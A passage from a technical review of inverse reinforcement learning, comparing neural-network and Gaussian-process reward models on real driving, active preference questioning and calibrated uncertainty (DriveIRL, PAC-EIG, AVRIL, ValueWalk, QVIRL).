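In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) tested a neural-network reward on a public road in heavy traffic. Their system, DriveIRL, came from the self-driving company Motional. They trained it on about 556 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, divided into 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds. They removed scenes with lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow other traffic.

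DriveIRL chooses a path in three steps:

1. Ordinary hand-written code proposes 50 to 150 paths that follow the planned route with different rates of braking and acceleration.
2. A safety filter removes any path from which the car could not brake in time if the vehicles ahead braked hard.
3. A network with about 88,700 parameters gives each remaining path a reward, and the car follows the best one.

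Training uses the MaxEnt formula, but sums over the proposed paths instead of all possible ones. There is no MDP to solve. The network's inputs are still hand-made features, such as the time until a possible collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the maximum jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).

In simulation, the researchers compared DriveIRL with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car in front, and with driving at a constant speed:

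| | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score | Distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.815 | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL without safety filter | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.830 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.898 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.992 | 3.96 |

DriveIRL drove much more like the human driver than the formula did, although its ride was less comfortable. Most of the reduction in tailgating came from the safety filter, not the learned reward. The other vehicles in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car, so some collisions might not have happened on a real road.

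As in Milton Keynes, performance depended on the network's architecture. The best network processed each group of features separately before combining them. It had a safety score of 0.925 on the validation scenes, compared with 0.816 for a plain network that received all the features at once.

On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the safety filter and 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. A safety driver took over in areas where the rules of the test required it. Without the filter, the driver also took over twice because of undesired behaviour. This shows that a learned reward can work in dense traffic, but fewer than 20 miles of driving is far too little to estimate its safety.

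Phan-Minh and colleagues did not compare DriveIRL with any other learned reward, linear or Gaussian-process. A Gaussian process would have been more practical here than in earlier IRL problems. Each demonstration depends only on the rewards of its own candidates, so a batch of 64 scenes needs at most 9,600 rewards and no planning. The team could therefore have used the small-batch methods that statisticians developed for large Gaussian processes. The hand-made features also suit a kernel better than raw laser scans do.

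### How far practice moved

No published experiment seems to train both a Gaussian-process reward and a neural-network reward on the same real driving data. Studies of real driving usually vary something else. For instance, *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports better predictions and faster training than three other popular IRL algorithms on recorded traffic. Its main contribution is a sampler that uses knowledge of how vehicles move to estimate the sum over possible paths, which improves planning rather than the reward model.

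Some researchers also kept linear rewards on purpose. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) wanted to explain how individual people drive, and considered a linear reward better suited to this because its weights are easy to interpret. Phan-Minh and colleagues call this the work closest to their own, but note that it learns only a handful of weights. In a study of driving styles, having a few weights that are easy to interpret can be more useful than a small gain in accuracy.

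The three large projects nevertheless all used networks. They give slightly less broad evidence of a general shift than three unrelated projects would, because Wulfmeier helped develop DeepIRL, led the Milton Keynes study and co-wrote the Google Maps paper. Motional's work is a more independent sign of adoption. Among the methods published in 2026, LFIRL uses networks throughout, while QVIRL applies a Gaussian-process kernel to features that a network has learned.

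The reasons for choosing a network also differed between projects. In Milton Keynes, the network could learn from raw laser data, and in Las Vegas, it could combine hand-made features nonlinearly. In Google Maps, adding a network to a very large table improved accuracy modestly.

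## What was lost with the Gaussian process, and when does it matter?

A Gaussian process gives a variance along with every reward it predicts, while DeepIRL's network gives only the reward. GPIRL, the leading Gaussian-process method, didn't use its variance, so the switch to networks mostly removed the option of using it, which Levine and colleagues had left for future work. Using the variance is valuable when a robot has to be reliable or can ask for more demonstrations, but makes little difference otherwise.

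### A variance that grows with distance

With a prior variance of 1 and a single known reward of 1, a Gaussian process predicts a reward of ρ with a variance of 1 − ρ² for any state whose correlation with the known point is ρ. With one feature and a kernel weight of 1, this gives:

| Distance from the known point | Correlation and predicted reward | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
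| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 1.18 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 2.15 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

By contrast, the output of a ReLU network continues in a straight line far from its training data. The network can therefore assign a very high or very low reward there without indicating that the value is uncertain.

### What GPIRL's uncertainty amounted to

Levine and colleagues suggested two uses for the variance that GPIRL discards. One was a "conservative" policy that avoids states with very uncertain rewards. The other was to tell the expert which states need more demonstrations.

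It would be easy to calculate the variance after training, but the result would be too small, because the formula treats the inducing rewards as known. If the demonstrations leave a variance of s² in the inducing reward, the variance at another state is really

1 − ρ² + ρ²s²

With ρ = 0.9 and s² = 0.5, this is 0.595, about three times the 0.19 in the table. At the inducing point, the formula gives 0, but the correct value is 0.5.

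The random states among GPIRL's inducing points make this worse, because the formula gives them zero variance even if the demonstrations contain almost no information about their rewards.

GPIRL and DeepIRL both produce a single MAP estimate, so neither provides a usable posterior. BNP-FIRL does, and so does the older Bayesian IRL method that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, which samples the reward by MCMC.

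Having a posterior doesn't make the reward accurate, though. In 2016, Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, compared several methods on a 32 × 32 objectworld. The average EVDs over eight runs included:

| Demonstrations | GPIRL | BNP-FIRL | Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 10.76 | 14.72 |
| 80 | 0.29 | 9.74 | 13.26 |
| 640 | 0.08 | 10.27 | 12.91 |

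GPIRL, which had no real posterior, performed far better than the two methods that had one. But the BNP-FIRL scores are strange. Choi and Kim had found the method about as good as GPIRL when the expert acted optimally, and here it hardly improved with 64 times as much data. The sampler could have stopped too early, or the expert model could have been a poor fit for the demonstrations, so I wouldn't read the table as evidence against posteriors in general.

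### A wrong kernel gives a wrong variance

The variance, 1 − ρ², is calculated from a correlation and not from the rewards, so its accuracy depends on the kernel. With a kernel that compares patterns cell by cell, the true reward on binaryworld can be more than three and a half standard deviations from the prediction.

GPIRL's tendency to switch off features can cause a less obvious failure. If no demonstration on a simulated highway includes a police car, nothing in the demonstrations depends on the distance to the police, so the penalty on feature weights pushes that feature's weight towards 0. At a weight of 0, the kernel treats a state right behind a police car as identical to the same state with no police nearby. Their correlation is 1 and the variance is 0, even though the expert never faced this situation. If the other weights sum to 1, GPIRL's small position noise would raise the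 variance to about 0.01, which is still far too low.

Averaging over several kernels would account for disagreement between them, which GPIRL misses by using only the single best kernel. Suppose the reward without police is known to be 1, and the learner gives equal probability to a kernel that ignores the police and one under which the two states are unrelated. For the state with police, the first kernel predicts a reward of 1 with no variance, and the second predicts 0 with a variance of 1. Averaging over both gives a prediction of 0.5 with a variance of 0.75.

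*Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) names the choice of kernel as a fundamental limitation of Gaussian-process regression, because the posterior depends heavily on the kernel and a good one is hard to choose. It also warns that the uncertainty estimates aren't robust to outliers or to a wrong noise distribution. In IRL, the noise distribution corresponds to the model of the expert's mistakes. If a driver repeats a bad habit 20 times, the MaxEnt model counts this as 20 pieces of evidence that the habit is rewarding, and the posterior becomes narrower around the wrong reward.

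### When uncertainty changes a decision

An agent that wants the highest expected total reward, and can't collect more data, has no use for the variance. The total is a sum of rewards, so its expected value depends only on the mean reward of each state. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that one can find the best policy of this kind by ordinary planning with the posterior mean. (The posterior mean can differ from a MAP estimate, so a posterior may still help a little.)

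The variance matters when a planner gives bad outcomes more weight than good ones. Suppose route A has an expected reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and route B has an expected reward of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1. Route B is better on average, but a cautious planner would take route A because, if the uncertainty is normally distributed, route B has an 11.5% chance of a true reward below 0.

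Real routes cross many states, so the planner needs the correlations between reward errors as well as an error bar for each state. If a route crosses ten states and each reward estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, the total has a standard deviation of 0.95 when the errors are independent and 3 when they are perfectly correlated. A Gaussian process supplies both the variances and the correlations.

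An unfamiliar state isn't necessarily a bad one, and a robot that avoids every uncertain state may never reach its goal. When an expert is available, it is often better for the robot to ask about uncertain states than to avoid them.

### Choosing the next demonstration

Bajgar and colleagues developed a method for this called PAC-EIG. The learner knows everything about the MDP except the reward. At each step it picks a start state, and the expert demonstrates from there. The expert chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β·Q*), as in BNP-FIRL, and the learner knows β.

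PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The aim is a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior. EIG stands for "expected information gain", which is how much a demonstration is expected to reduce uncertainty about a chosen quantity. Most of the design work is choosing that quantity.

Uncertainty about the current policy's total loss can fail to show when a demonstration would be useful. Suppose the learner's current action has a value of 0, and two other actions have values of +50 and −100 in an unknown order. The learner is certain that it is losing 50, so it has no uncertainty about the loss, even though a demonstration would probably reveal which action gains 50.

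PAC-EIG therefore compares the current action with each alternative separately, and gives each comparison one of these labels:

- "correct" if the alternative is no better
- "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than ε(1 − γ)
- "not correct" if it is better by at least that much

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.01, since a loss of 0.01 at every step adds up to 0.1. The method then works as follows:

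1. Draw samples of Q* from the posterior, given all the demonstrations so far.
2. Work out the labels for each sample.
3. For each possible start state, simulate the expert's demonstrations under the samples.
4. Calculate how much a demonstration from that state would reveal about the labels, on average.
5. Ask for a demonstration from the state with the highest score.

For example, suppose two actions are plausible in some state, the better one is worth 1 more than the other, and the learner has no idea which is better. With β = 2, the expert picks the better action 88% of the time. Seeing one choice provides 0.47 bits of information. (A full bit would settle the question.)

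In a "jail" state, by contrast, all five actions do nothing. The expert picks at random, so the choice is hard to predict, with an entropy of 2.32 bits, but it reveals nothing about the reward. Kweon and colleagues' earlier method (2023) selects the states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. It therefore selects the jail over the informative state, whose entropy is 1 bit, and keeps doing so forever.

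Another earlier method, ActiveVaR, queries the state from which the current policy might lose the most. This is more sensible, but it can choose the less useful state to query. Suppose the first choice on a path is worth +2 or −2, the second is worth +10 or −10, and the learner doesn't know which action is better at either state. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible loss is 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If the two states are equally likely starting points, learning the right first action reduces the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while learning the right second action reduces it to 1.

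Bajgar and colleagues tested these methods with simulated experts on gridworlds, using 16 random versions of each:

| Gridworld | Unknown rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 with a jail | 3 | PAC-EIG and a version that targets the reward itself found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations every time. The method of Kweon and colleagues learned nothing useful. |
| 10 × 10 with two possible starts | 100 | A weighted version of PAC-EIG reached zero loss by step 50, well ahead of the others. |
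| 8 × 8 with any start | 64 | PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR did about equally well, and the other earlier methods did worse. |

The weighted version multiplies each possible loss by how often the current policy visits the state. On the 10 × 10 grid, plain PAC-EIG did no better than ActiveVaR, so the weighted version's advantage came from giving little weight to states that the policy rarely reaches. Each query produced a single action, so 50 actions were enough on a grid with 100 unknown rewards.

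The method also comes with a proof that plain PAC-EIG eventually reaches its target. The guaranteed number of steps is at most

4 log(3)·A³(A − 1)⁴S² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

for A actions and S states. With the settings of the 10 × 10 grid and δ = 0.1, this comes to about nine trillion. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight. Its practical value is in ruling out the kind of permanent failure that the jail causes.

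These results support what Levine and colleagues suggested in 2011, though the learner didn't use GPIRL's kind of prior. On the two larger grids, every state has its own independent reward, which amounts to a Gaussian process with all correlations between states set to 0. A kernel that connected similar states might reduce the number of questions further, since each answer would then provide evidence about many states. Bajgar and colleagues didn't test this. Their simulated expert also made exactly the kind of mistakes the learner assumed, but real people won't.

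The main drawback is the computation needed for sampling, as it was for BNP-FIRL. On the larger grids, Bajgar and colleagues used a faster sampler that works mainly with values and then converts them to rewards. Each step on the 10 × 10 grid still took about five minutes on one processor thread, or 12.5 hours for a full run of 150 steps. They also tried a variational approximation, but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing questions.

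Researchers who learn constraints from demonstrations have made a similar change with actual Gaussian processes. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) points out that earlier work used only the posterior mean. It also draws sample functions from the posterior to learn from fewer demonstrations.

### Learning from bad examples and near misses

GPIRL needed fewer demonstrations than DeepIRL on objectworld, and scarce data is still the usual reason for choosing a Gaussian-process reward. Lee and colleagues' method gets more out of a small dataset by including demonstrations of what not to do, which provide evidence about the low-reward areas that experts avoid.

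Each demonstrator has a proficiency between −1 and +1, and the kernel multiplies the usual correlation by cos(π/2 × the difference in proficiency). This factor is −1 between a perfect expert and a perfectly bad demonstrator, so whatever the bad demonstrator seems to like gets a lower reward. With 160 demonstrations, 30% of them bad, the EVD was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for GPIRL with 320 good demonstrations. With only ten demonstrations, half of them bad, the EVD was 0.79, worse than GPIRL's 0.66.

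The simulated bad demonstrators pursued the exact opposite of the true reward. People who fail at a task usually do some of it right, so real failures would be less informative. Lee and colleagues also left neural networks out of the comparison, although DeepIRL had appeared the year before.

Traffic-safety researchers have used Gaussian-process rewards to model pedestrians and cyclists. Near misses are much rarer than ordinary crossings, so a method that can learn from few examples is attractive. Nasernejad's thesis, *Modeling pedestrian behavior in pedestrian-vehicle near misses using inverse reinforcement learning algorithms*, applied a continuous version of GPIRL to video from a busy intersection in Shanghai. It also used an adversarial neural-network method that gives the pedestrian and the driver separate rewards. Both methods predicted the pedestrians' evasive actions accurately.

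*Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* compares the two approaches on recorded conflicts, also from Shanghai, and is one of the few comparisons on real traffic. The adversarial method predicted paths and evasive actions better than the Gaussian process did. But the Gaussian-process version modelled only one road user as making decisions, while the adversarial version modelled both. People in a near miss react to each other, so this difference could explain the improvement even if the neural network contributed nothing.

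### Learning from a few answers

The best current case for Gaussian-process rewards comes from a slightly different problem, in which people compare two behaviours instead of demonstrating one. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used such comparisons to teach a robot arm a form of mini-golf. The reward depends on the speed and angle of the shot, and people were asked questions like "Did you prefer the first shot or the second?"

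A Gaussian process suits this problem because each answer depends on only two rewards, one for each shot, so updating the model doesn't require solving an MDP. Bıyık and colleagues can therefore compute an approximate posterior with covariance (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where K is the kernel matrix and W measures how strongly the answers constrain the rewards. For a single reward with a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + w), where w is the single entry of W. It stays at 1 without evidence and falls to 0.1 if w is 9. GPIRL's variance formula has no term like W.

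The robot picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which favours shots that the model can't rank but the person can easily tell apart. Ten people each answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five test questions:

| Reward model | Choice of questions | Test answers predicted | Rating of the robot's final shot (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Most informative | 74% | 6.9 |
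| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Most informative | 62% | 3.4 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the variance itself is useful, since both have the same reward model and number of answers. But the study was small, with only 50 test answers in total, so 74% and 62% are 37 and 31 correct predictions. The task was also unfair to the linear model, which can never prefer a medium speed or angle to both extremes.

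Bıyık and colleagues argue that neural networks have too many parameters for this kind of questioning, but they didn't test one. They also assume only a few features, because Gaussian-process regression takes a lot of computation when there are many.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, use a Gaussian-process reward to personalise devices such as exoskeletons, which assist a person's movements. A user has to try out each new setting for about two minutes, so answers are expensive. The method learns how the settings affect outcomes such as the effort of walking, and how much the user values each outcome. With 30 simulated users and eight outcomes, the number of answers needed to predict preferences with 10% error was:

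| Choice of questions | Answers | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Most information about the reward | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Park and Collins's rule | 413 | 13.8 hours |

The rule also accounts for how well the model can predict the outcomes of a setting, because an informative comparison is useless if the device can't reliably produce it. Almost 14 hours is still a lot to ask of one person, but the test included many pairs that users would find nearly equal. On clearer choices, about 50 answers were enough. A linear reward never reached 10% error.

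Most of the simulated users had preferences drawn from the same type of Gaussian process that the learner used, which made the task easier. Park and Collins also tried users with other kinds of preferences, including some from a random neural network. After 1,000 answers, the error was between 6.4% and 7.7% in every case, so a somewhat wrong kernel did little harm to the predictions. But all these preferences were fairly smooth, and the test didn't measure whether the variances were accurate.

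Park and Collins found that choosing questions for their information about the reward was worse than choosing at random with the largest number of outcomes they tried. They suggest that this rule favors remote regions where posterior samples disagree. Distances help explain why. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and has a kernel weight of 4. At the average squared distance between two random points, knowing the reward at one leaves a variance of 0.74 at the other with two features, and 0.995 with eight. When nearly every point is far from the data, high variance no longer identifies the questions worth asking.

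Gaussian processes remain common where each trial takes a lot of time or money and there are few parameters to tune. For example, *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) uses them to tune controllers from both comparisons and measurements. But neural networks are now used for this kind of learning too. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains a network on a few initial answers, then keeps a normal distribution over a small subspace of its weights and uses this distribution to choose the remaining questions.

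## Can neural reward models report trustworthy uncertainty?

A model's uncertainty is calibrated if, for example, its 90% credible intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time. In August 2026, the neural method QVIRL met this standard on small gridworlds. Nobody seems to have shown the same for a reward learned from real driving. Most neural reward models used there give no uncertainty estimate. The simplest way to add one is to train several networks and see where they disagree.

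### Ensembles of reward networks

In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble of 16 convolutional networks for an all-terrain vehicle, using about an hour of human driving. Each network turns terrain features measured by laser, such as slope and roughness, into a map of driving costs. As in DeepIRL, training uses the difference between demonstrated and expected visits to each location, but a fast sampling-based planner estimates the expected visits. Each training step updates one randomly chosen network.

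The vehicle needs a single map, so the researchers combined the 16 costs in each cell using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over one end of a distribution. A setting of 0.9 averages the highest 10% of costs, −0.9 averages the lowest 10%, and 0 averages them all. Ten percent of 16 networks is 1.6, so the 0.9 and −0.9 settings each depend on only one or two networks per cell.

They compared these maps with a hand-made one on a 1.6 km course:

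| Cost map | Interventions by the safety driver | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Ensemble, optimistic (−0.9) | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Ensemble, average (0) | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Ensemble, cautious (0.9) | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

The vehicle needed about half as many interventions with the learned maps, but adding caution mainly changed its route and didn't reduce interventions further. In one place, the cautious vehicle drove around a patch of grass about 25 cm high that it crossed with some of the other maps. Triest and colleagues leave open how to choose the right level of caution, and they didn't test whether the networks disagreed most where their costs were most wrong.

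Disagreement between networks can also be much smaller than the real uncertainty. In the earlier two-branch example, suppose the expert picks A in three of four demonstrations. If the model has one reward per branch, every member of an ensemble reaches the same best-fitting reward difference, 1.10, so their disagreement is zero. It is also zero if the expert picks A in 300 of 400 demonstrations, although the standard error of the difference is about 1.15 with four demonstrations and 0.12 with 400.

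Triest and colleagues saw something similar with an ensemble of linear models. Its cost maps hardly changed with the CVaR setting, while the neural networks' maps did change. The linear ensemble reproduced the drivers' paths almost as well (an error of 1.85, against 1.79 for the best networks), so it's unlikely that its costs were that much more certain. Training each member on a different random sample of the demonstrations would reveal some of the missing uncertainty.

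Combining the costs cell by cell can also overstate a route's total cost. Suppose one network assigns costs of 1 and 3 to the two cells on a route, and another assigns 3 and 1. The total is 4 under both networks, but adding up the worst cost in each cell gives 6. Calculating the route's total under each network first would avoid this.

Ensembles are also the most common way to estimate uncertainty in the reward models used to train language models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Most studies adopt one method without systematically comparing it with others. *RewardUQ* made such a comparison and found that the model's size and starting weights affected performance most.

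### AVRIL: a network that outputs a variance

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to approximate the posterior itself. Their method, AVRIL, trains one network to output the mean and variance of each reward and another to output Q-values, which predict the expert's actions. For each recorded step, the training objective adds up three terms:

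- the log-probability of the expert's action, given the Q-values
- a penalty for moving the reward distribution away from its prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence
- λ times the log-density that the reward distribution gives to the reward implied by the Q-values, Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′)

AVRIL needs only one training run and no model of the environment, so it can learn from records alone. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to intensive-care data, where the learned reward for putting a patient on a ventilator rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell.

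AVRIL's weakness is that it ties the reward distribution to a single estimate of the Q-values, as if that estimate were certain. Each possible reward function has its own optimal Q-values, so a posterior over rewards requires a distribution over Q-values too. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that training both networks together is "theoretically suspect".

A small calculation, which is not from their paper, shows the effect on the variance. Suppose the Q-values imply a reward of 0 and the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For λ below 1, the objective is highest when the variance is 1 − λ, which is 0.8 for λ = 0.2 and 0.1 for λ = 0.9. If λ is 1 or more, a narrower distribution always scores better, so the variance collapses to 0. In this example, the uncertainty depends on the choice of λ and not on the number of demonstrations, because each recorded step adds the same two terms.

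For their QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues ran a version of AVRIL on a 3 × 3 gridworld, giving it the environment's dynamics, and found a similar sensitivity to λ. At λ = 0.1, the posterior was essentially the prior. At 0.2, the posterior standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it should have been between 40 and 64. At 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight of the nine.

In Chan and van der Schaar's gridworld map, AVRIL's standard deviation is highest where the expert rarely went, as it should be. But AVRIL leaves the prior almost unchanged in states missing from the demonstrations, so it can produce this pattern even when it is far too confident elsewhere.

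### ValueWalk: sampling Q-values

Sampling avoids relying on a single estimate of Q. Older MCMC methods for Bayesian IRL propose a reward and then plan to find its Q-values. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduced ValueWalk, which instead proposes Q-values and computes the reward from them by subtraction, as IQ-Learn does. The Q-values give the likelihood of the demonstrations and the reward gives the prior probability, so no planning is necessary.

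This calculation also has a gradient, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to find candidates that are far away but still plausible. Bajgar and colleagues compared it with PolicyWalk, the sampler from Ramachandran and Amir's original Bayesian IRL method. Successive MCMC samples resemble each other, so they measured the time per effective sample, meaning the equivalent of one independent sample:

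| States in the gridworld | PolicyWalk | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 seconds | 0.20 seconds |
| 36 | 9.00 seconds | 0.71 seconds |
| 144 | 246.43 seconds | 0.77 seconds |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would need about 68 hours to draw 1,000 effective samples, and ValueWalk would need about 13 minutes. On the smallest grid, the two samplers produced matching posteriors, but AVRIL's posterior was much too narrow in some states.

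The samples also show why a normal distribution can be a poor fit. The posterior for one hazard cell, which had a reward of −30, had a long tail of very negative values because an expert who avoids a cell shows that it is bad but not how bad.

For problems with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates Q. It reached expert-level performance on three simulated control tasks with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, but training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. Parallel computing may not eliminate a difference this large. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* reports a peak speedup of 4.79 times for a different sampler, with a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

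### How QVIRL works

QVIRL keeps ValueWalk's idea of a distribution over Q-values but trains a network to describe it instead of drawing samples. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The network takes a state and an action. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the optimal Q-value, along with an embedding, which is a short list of learned numbers.
2. A Gaussian kernel compares the embeddings to give the correlation between any two Q-values.
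3. A formula turns the uncertain Q-values into probabilities for the expert's actions.
4. Another formula approximates the distribution of the next state's value, which is the highest Q-value available there.
5. The Bellman equation gives a distribution for the reward: Q(s,a) minus γ times the next state's value.
6. Training adjusts the network to make the expert's actions more probable while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior.

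The deep kernel in step 2 is GPIRL's ordinary kernel applied to learned embeddings.

Step 3 makes the predictions less confident when the Q-values are uncertain. Suppose an expert with reliability β = 2 chooses between two actions whose mean Q-values differ by 1. If the Q-values were known exactly, the expert would pick the better action 88% of the time. If each Q-value has a standard deviation of 1 and their errors are independent, QVIRL predicts 75%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it predicts 86%, because an error that raises both Q-values equally doesn't affect the choice.

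Step 4 takes the highest of several normally distributed values, which isn't itself normally distributed, so QVIRL uses an approximation Charles Clark published in 1961. The method adds one action at a time and replaces each maximum with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. For two independent Q-values with means of 4 and standard deviations of 1, the maximum has a mean of 4.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83.

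Step 5 shows why the correlations matter. Suppose Q(s,a) has a mean of 5, the next state's value has a mean of 4, both have a standard deviation of 1, and γ is 0.9. The mean reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. If the correlation is ρ, the variance is:

1 − 2 × 0.9 × ρ + 0.9²

The reward's standard deviation is 1.35 with ρ = 0 but 0.44 with ρ = 0.9, where most of the uncertainty cancels in the subtraction. A network that output only means and variances would give the same output in both cases.

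QVIRL uses a Gaussian process as its prior over rewards in continuous environments. For Lunar Lander and the highway simulator, the prior's kernel has one length scale per feature, much like GPIRL's feature weights. For Atari games, Bajgar and colleagues combined kernels that compare image patches, movement between frames and overall layout, and chose the mixture separately for each game. A person therefore still has to decide what makes two states similar, but only for the prior, while the network learns its own features from the pixels.

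### Calibration on gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds. Each had five demonstrations of up to five steps, so the expert visited at most 25 of the 64 states. ValueWalk provided 5,000 samples per grid as a reference posterior. The researchers gave AVRIL a small advantage by tuning its λ on ten other grids to match that reference.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
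|---|---|---|---|
| True reward within the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability within the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log-density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

The returns are on a scale where a random policy earns 0 and the optimal policy earns 100.

QVIRL's intervals are well calibrated here, but coverage alone is a weak test. The experiment drew each state's reward from the learner's prior, a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3, so a model that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also achieve 90% coverage.

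The log-density is more informative because it is higher when intervals are narrow as well as correct. The prior alone would score about −2.52, so QVIRL's −2.44 means it gave the true reward only about 8% more density than the prior did in a typical state. ValueWalk hardly did better, so the limit was the data. Twenty-five actions don't reveal much about 64 rewards. AVRIL scored far below the prior, so training made its reward estimates worse.

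QVIRL didn't fully match ValueWalk's reference posterior. The total variation distance between their predicted action probabilities was 0.207, so they put about a fifth of the probability on different actions. QVIRL was only slightly closer to ValueWalk than AVRIL was, at 0.250.

Bajgar and colleagues also tested cautious policies, which maximise the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in a method's own posterior. They scored each policy on the worst 10% of cases in the reference posterior:

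| Worst-case return | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for the mean reward | 59.9 | 49.0 | −86.3 |
| Cautious policy | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

Cautious planning improved QVIRL's worst-case results by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error, and reduced the true return from 70.8 to 66.9. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. That is a serious limitation for safety, since a cautious planner depends on the tails.

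### Lunar Lander, highway driving and Atari

ValueWalk wasn't available as a reference in the larger environments, so those tests measured performance and action predictions instead. In Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a simulated spacecraft. In the highway simulator, it drives among other vehicles and observes its own position and speed and those of the four nearest vehicles. The experts in both environments were agents trained by reinforcement learning.

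QVIRL reached expert-like performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, IQ-Learn, an ensemble of IQ-Learn models and behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. Its results also varied less between runs. The other methods matched its performance once they had 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in the highway task. After a single demonstration, QVIRL gave a high probability to expert actions it hadn't seen, while the other methods overfitted.

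The active-learning tests give more direct evidence that the uncertainty is useful. On the random gridworlds, with up to 30 questions, QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. Bajgar and colleagues had developed Reward-EIG, the version of PAC-EIG that targets the reward itself, only for finite state spaces. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL did substantially better when it chose the starting states for new demonstrations using Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR than when it chose them at random. The reward model was the same each time, so the gain came from using its uncertainty.

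On Atari, QVIRL's network learned directly from the pixels of 20 demonstrations per game. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian IRL method to do this.

| | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
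| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn, with score differences within the margin of error. It also predicted held-out expert actions much better, partly because its predictions, unlike those of the other methods, account for uncertainty in the Q-values.

Still, these log-likelihoods are poor in absolute terms. Both games normally have six actions, so giving each a probability of one sixth would score −1.79 per action, which is better than the score of any method in the table. A well-calibrated model shouldn't score worse than a uniform guess. QVIRL was less overconfident than the other methods on Atari, but its good calibration on gridworlds doesn't seem to have carried over.

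Training takes a reasonable amount of computing time. Outside Atari, each training run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. On a graphics processor, Pong took about 90 minutes and Space Invaders about seven hours.

### States without data

A GP's variance returns to its prior level far from the data. QVIRL's network isn't guaranteed to do this, because its posterior is "trained only where data are provided". In an unfamiliar state, the network might output a small standard deviation because training didn't constrain its output there.

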